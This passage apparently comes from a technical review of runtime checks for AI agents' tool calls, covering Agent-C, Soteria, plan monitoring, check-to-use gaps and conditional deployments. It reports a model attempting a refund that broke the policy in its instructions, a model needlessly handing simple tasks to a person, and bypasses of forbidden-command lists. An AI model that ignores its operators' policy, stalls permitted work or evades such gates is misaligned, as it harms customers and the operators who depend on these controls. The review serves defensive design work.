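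Part of LivePlan's detection relies on long phases having been more common in failed runs, which is the regularity that Naagarajan and Streif warn about. This is a reasonable basis for a suggestion that leaves the agent free to carry on, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a run a failure.

LivePlan's rules cover repetition and the order of work, but not facts about the world, so they would miss the colleague's edit, as BPOP's inferred order would. Liu and colleagues also let an action through after five consecutive blocks so that the run doesn't stall. This is a sensible compromise for a patch that a developer will review, but it would be dangerous for a deployment.

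### Gates before the tool call

A gate can enforce a condition regardless of the model's output. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a refund for goods that haven't been returned. The agent looks up the order, whose return status is "not shipped", checks the return policy and tries to refund $127. The gate blocks the call because it requires the status "received", and the agent then asks for confirmation of the return.

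The gate in this example records the established facts, the source of each fact and the remaining obligations. Barke and Murali stress that facts expire. A calendar agent that looked up someone's availability early in a conversation should check again before it books the meeting. The refund gate needs the same rule because the parcel could arrive after the agent reads the order, and the gate would then wrongly block the refund. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

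#### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a gate that checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. Developers write rules about the sequence of calls and the state of the tools. For example, an agent may look up an order only if it has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, tests the proposed call against these rules.

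If a call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another. With open models, it can go back to the part of the call that caused the problem and make the same choice less likely. Commercial models don't expose enough of their internal probabilities for this, so Agent-C asks for a whole new call. It keeps trying until it gets an acceptable call or reaches a retry limit.

In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid for by credit card. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the PayPal refund even though the policy was in its instructions. With Agent-C, the gate looked up the original payment method, and the agent refused the refund and passed the case to a person.

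| | Tasks within the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 alone | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

The guarantee covers only the rules that someone has written down. It holds if the gate gets accurate answers when it queries a tool's state, and if that state doesn't change before the call takes effect.

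#### Soteria

He, Desai and colleagues' *SOTERIA* (2026) combines a gate with a plan that is verified before the run. A language model writes the plan as a set of states, with tool calls leading from one state to the next and conditions for choosing between branches. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that every call meets its contract, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the policy. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again, up to eight times. If no attempt fully succeeds, Soteria can start with a partly verified plan.

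During the run, the agent sees the remaining steps but may depart from them. The gate blocks any proposed call that would break a rule when added to the record of past calls. A stricter mode permits only calls that the plan allows at that point.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 airline, retail and office tasks with four models. It had no rule violations in any setting, whereas the best competing method followed the rules in at most 93% of tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, 88.0% of airline tasks were completed without a violation using Soteria, compared with 56.0% using the best competing method. For retail tasks, the shares were 90.4% and 46.5%.

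| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verified plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Verified plan with reusable parts | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| The above with the gate | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plan removed few violations because the agent could still depart from it. The gate removed the rest. Zero violations is expected, since the gate enforces the same rules that the evaluation counts, so the success rates are more informative. But the success rates are less certain than they appear in the table. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the best competitor tested averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

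With Soteria, the written plan also helped by showing Opus 4.6 which change to make next. In the retail tasks, Opus 4.6 without Soteria often collected everything it needed and then handed the customer to a person. In one case it made 11 lookups for a simple exchange and gave up.

The gate can also prevent a task from finishing. Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the office tasks without protection, but only 11.6% within the rules. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all within the rules. In airline conversations, Soteria writes a new plan at every turn, which raised Opus's cost per task from $0.32 to $0.80. On the office tasks, which need only one plan, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

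The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts describe. He and colleagues had a model draft 98 rules and then reviewed them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. They also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A company would get that chance only after something had gone wrong. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) found the same dependence on correct rules across 39 papers. None of their enforcement methods handles errors by the person who writes the policy. One study in that survey tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands and found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the kind of bypass.

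### A fixed rule or the remaining steps of this task?

Agent-C and Soteria enforce rules that apply to every task of a certain type. Monitoring causal links, or regressing the goal through the plan, instead checks whether the facts that the current task's remaining steps need are still true.

| Check | Migration (a3) | Deployment (a4) |
|---|---|---|
| Past calls: a passing test must precede a deployment | goes ahead | goes ahead with untested code |
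| Current state: the deployed code must match the last passing test | goes ahead | blocked |
| Remaining steps: present facts must support both actions and the goal | held back | not reached |

A rule about past calls is easy to enforce because the gate only needs its own log. But a passing test stays in the log after a later edit, even though the result may be out of date. Soteria's rule for cancelling a reservation has the same problem. It requires an earlier call to have confirmed that no flight has departed, so it still passes if a flight departs between that call and the cancellation. Agent-C can avoid this with a rule that queries the current state.

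Rules about the current state protect the migration only if somebody has written one for it. The migration tool can't require "tested" for every migration, since many have nothing to do with a new version of the code. The condition matters here only because a deployment follows. To hold the migration back, the program needs the agent's remaining plan, or at least a declaration of what the plan depends on, as in PlanFence.

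This kind of check can fail when the plan is wrong or incomplete. If the agent omits the deployment from its plan and then deploys anyway, a monitor that follows the plan won't protect the condition "tested". A fixed rule for the deployment still applies, even when a customer has talked the agent into a different plan. An organization can also review a fixed rule once and use it thousands of times. It can therefore use fixed rules for actions that are never acceptable without a certain condition, and plan monitoring for conditions that matter only in the current task.

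A plan also helps with duties that come after an action. One of Soteria's rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate can't check this at the time of the write, because the read hasn't happened yet. Soteria can verify that the plan includes the reading step, then check at the end that the agent took it. But a proof made before the run doesn't cover the colleague's edit, because the edit isn't an action in the plan.

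### The check-to-use gap

When a check comes before an action, the fact being checked can change in between. Security researchers call the resulting errors time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) vulnerabilities. For example, an agent may read a file, spend several seconds deciding what to do, and then act on the file after someone has replaced it. Only 2 of the 39 papers that Rashidi reviewed were mainly about this problem.

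Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the gap between a check and the action that relies on it, using 66 tasks involving banking, messaging, travel and office work. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks had a possible gap, because one call read something that a later call relied on being unchanged. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o: rewriting the user's request to encourage fresh checks, watching for risky pairs of calls, and joining such pairs into a single tool.

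With all three defences, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. The detector found only 14% of the vulnerable plans that the agent produced. It used only tool descriptions, which don't show whether a task depends on the value that the agent read. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the hand labelling, in which 55 of the 66 original plans were labelled vulnerable. If the 12% counts only the cases that the detector found, it leaves out most of the vulnerable runs.

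Joining two calls had a clearer effect. In the messaging tasks, it cut the average time between check and action from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the next call. If changes occur at random about once a minute, the chance of a change during the gap falls from 2.8% to 0.1%. An attacker who can detect the check and respond quickly may still succeed. Removing the gap requires the system that holds the fact to check it and make the change in one indivisible operation.

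### Deploying only if the code is still version 3

A conditional write combines the check and the action in one step. The agent tests version 3, then calls the deploy tool with the instruction "deploy only if the code is still version 3". The system that stores the code checks that the current version is 3 and, if it is, deploys it without allowing an edit in between. Otherwise, it changes nothing and returns the current version number.

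| Time | Gate followed by an ordinary deployment | Conditional deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | gate finds version 3, which passed the tests | gate finds version 3, which passed the tests |
| 14:00:01 | colleague saves version 4 | colleague saves version 4 |
| 14:00:02 | tool deploys the current code, version 4 | tool finds version 4 and refuses |

The gate is still useful because it can reject a call early and return the reason. The conditional write catches changes made after the gate's check, but only if every edit goes through the same system. A colleague who changes the files directly on the server bypasses the version number.

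The result of the check also depends on what it compares. Suppose the colleague undoes the edit and the system saves the restored code as version 5. The code is now identical to what passed the tests, so a check that compares fingerprints allows the deployment, but one that compares version numbers blocks it.

Conditional writes also make retries safer. If the connection fails during a deployment, the agent may not know whether the new version is live. A plain retry could restart the service or overwrite a later release. With the instruction "switch to version 3 only if the service is still running version 2", a retry has no effect if the first call worked.

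#### Facts in several systems

The migration is harder to protect. It changes the database, but "tested" depends on the code, which another system stores. The database can't compare the code version and change its own structure in one indivisible operation, so a colleague can edit the code between the migration tool's check and the migration. The conditional deployment would keep the untested code out of service but leave the release half finished.

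The team could use a lock to block edits from the start of the tests until the deployment is over. This protects both steps, but everyone else has to wait, and a crashed agent may leave the lock in place. A time limit ensures that an abandoned lock is released, but if the lock expires during a slow migration, the protection ends too.

Another solution is to store an unchangeable copy of version 3, then test and deploy that copy. Later edits can't make its test result out of date, so the migration can go ahead. But version 3 will go live even if version 4 contains an urgent fix. The team also can't freeze every condition this way, because a manager can withdraw an approval and a security certificate can expire.

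For facts that the team can't freeze, the program can check whether they all held at the same time. Suppose the code, the database and an approval are in three systems, which the program queries one after another, and each takes 0.2 seconds to answer. When the third answer arrives, the first is 0.4 seconds old. If the program then reads all three version numbers again and none has changed, all three facts held together at the moment between the two rounds, provided that version numbers never repeat. The facts could still change before the deployment, so the program also needs a check after it and a way to restore the old version.

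### When a fact cannot be confirmed

The check itself can fail, for example because the test server is down or two systems give different answers. The program can then block the action, ask a person or continue. The right choice depends on how likely the fact is to hold and how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose acting on a false condition causes a loss of 100, blocking an action whose condition holds causes a loss of 10 through delay, and asking a person causes a loss of 2. Assume for now that the person always answers correctly. The table gives the expected loss from each choice.

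| Chance that the fact holds | Continue | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 2 | 9.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 10% | 90 | 2 | 1 |

With these figures, the program should continue above 98%, block below 20% and ask in between. If the action is irreversible and a mistake causes a loss of 1,000, the program should continue only above 99.8%. For a lookup that changes nothing, where a mistake causes a loss of 1, asking is never worthwhile. A single policy for all tools will therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

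People also make mistakes, especially if the agent asks constantly. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and approving one request after another. If the person catches only half of the false conditions, asking when a condition has a 95% chance of being true has an expected loss of 4.5, only slightly less than the 5 from continuing. The person needs to see the evidence with the request. "The tests passed on version 3 and the current code is version 4" is much easier to judge than "Deploy now?"

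Asking a person for approval also reopens the check-to-use gap, because an answer may take hours. So an approval should name the exact action and the versions it covers. One of Barke and Murali's rules requires a confirmation to match the original request and lets the agent use it only once. If the release manager approves version 3 and the colleague saves version 4 before the deployment starts, the deploy tool should refuse the call and the agent should ask again.
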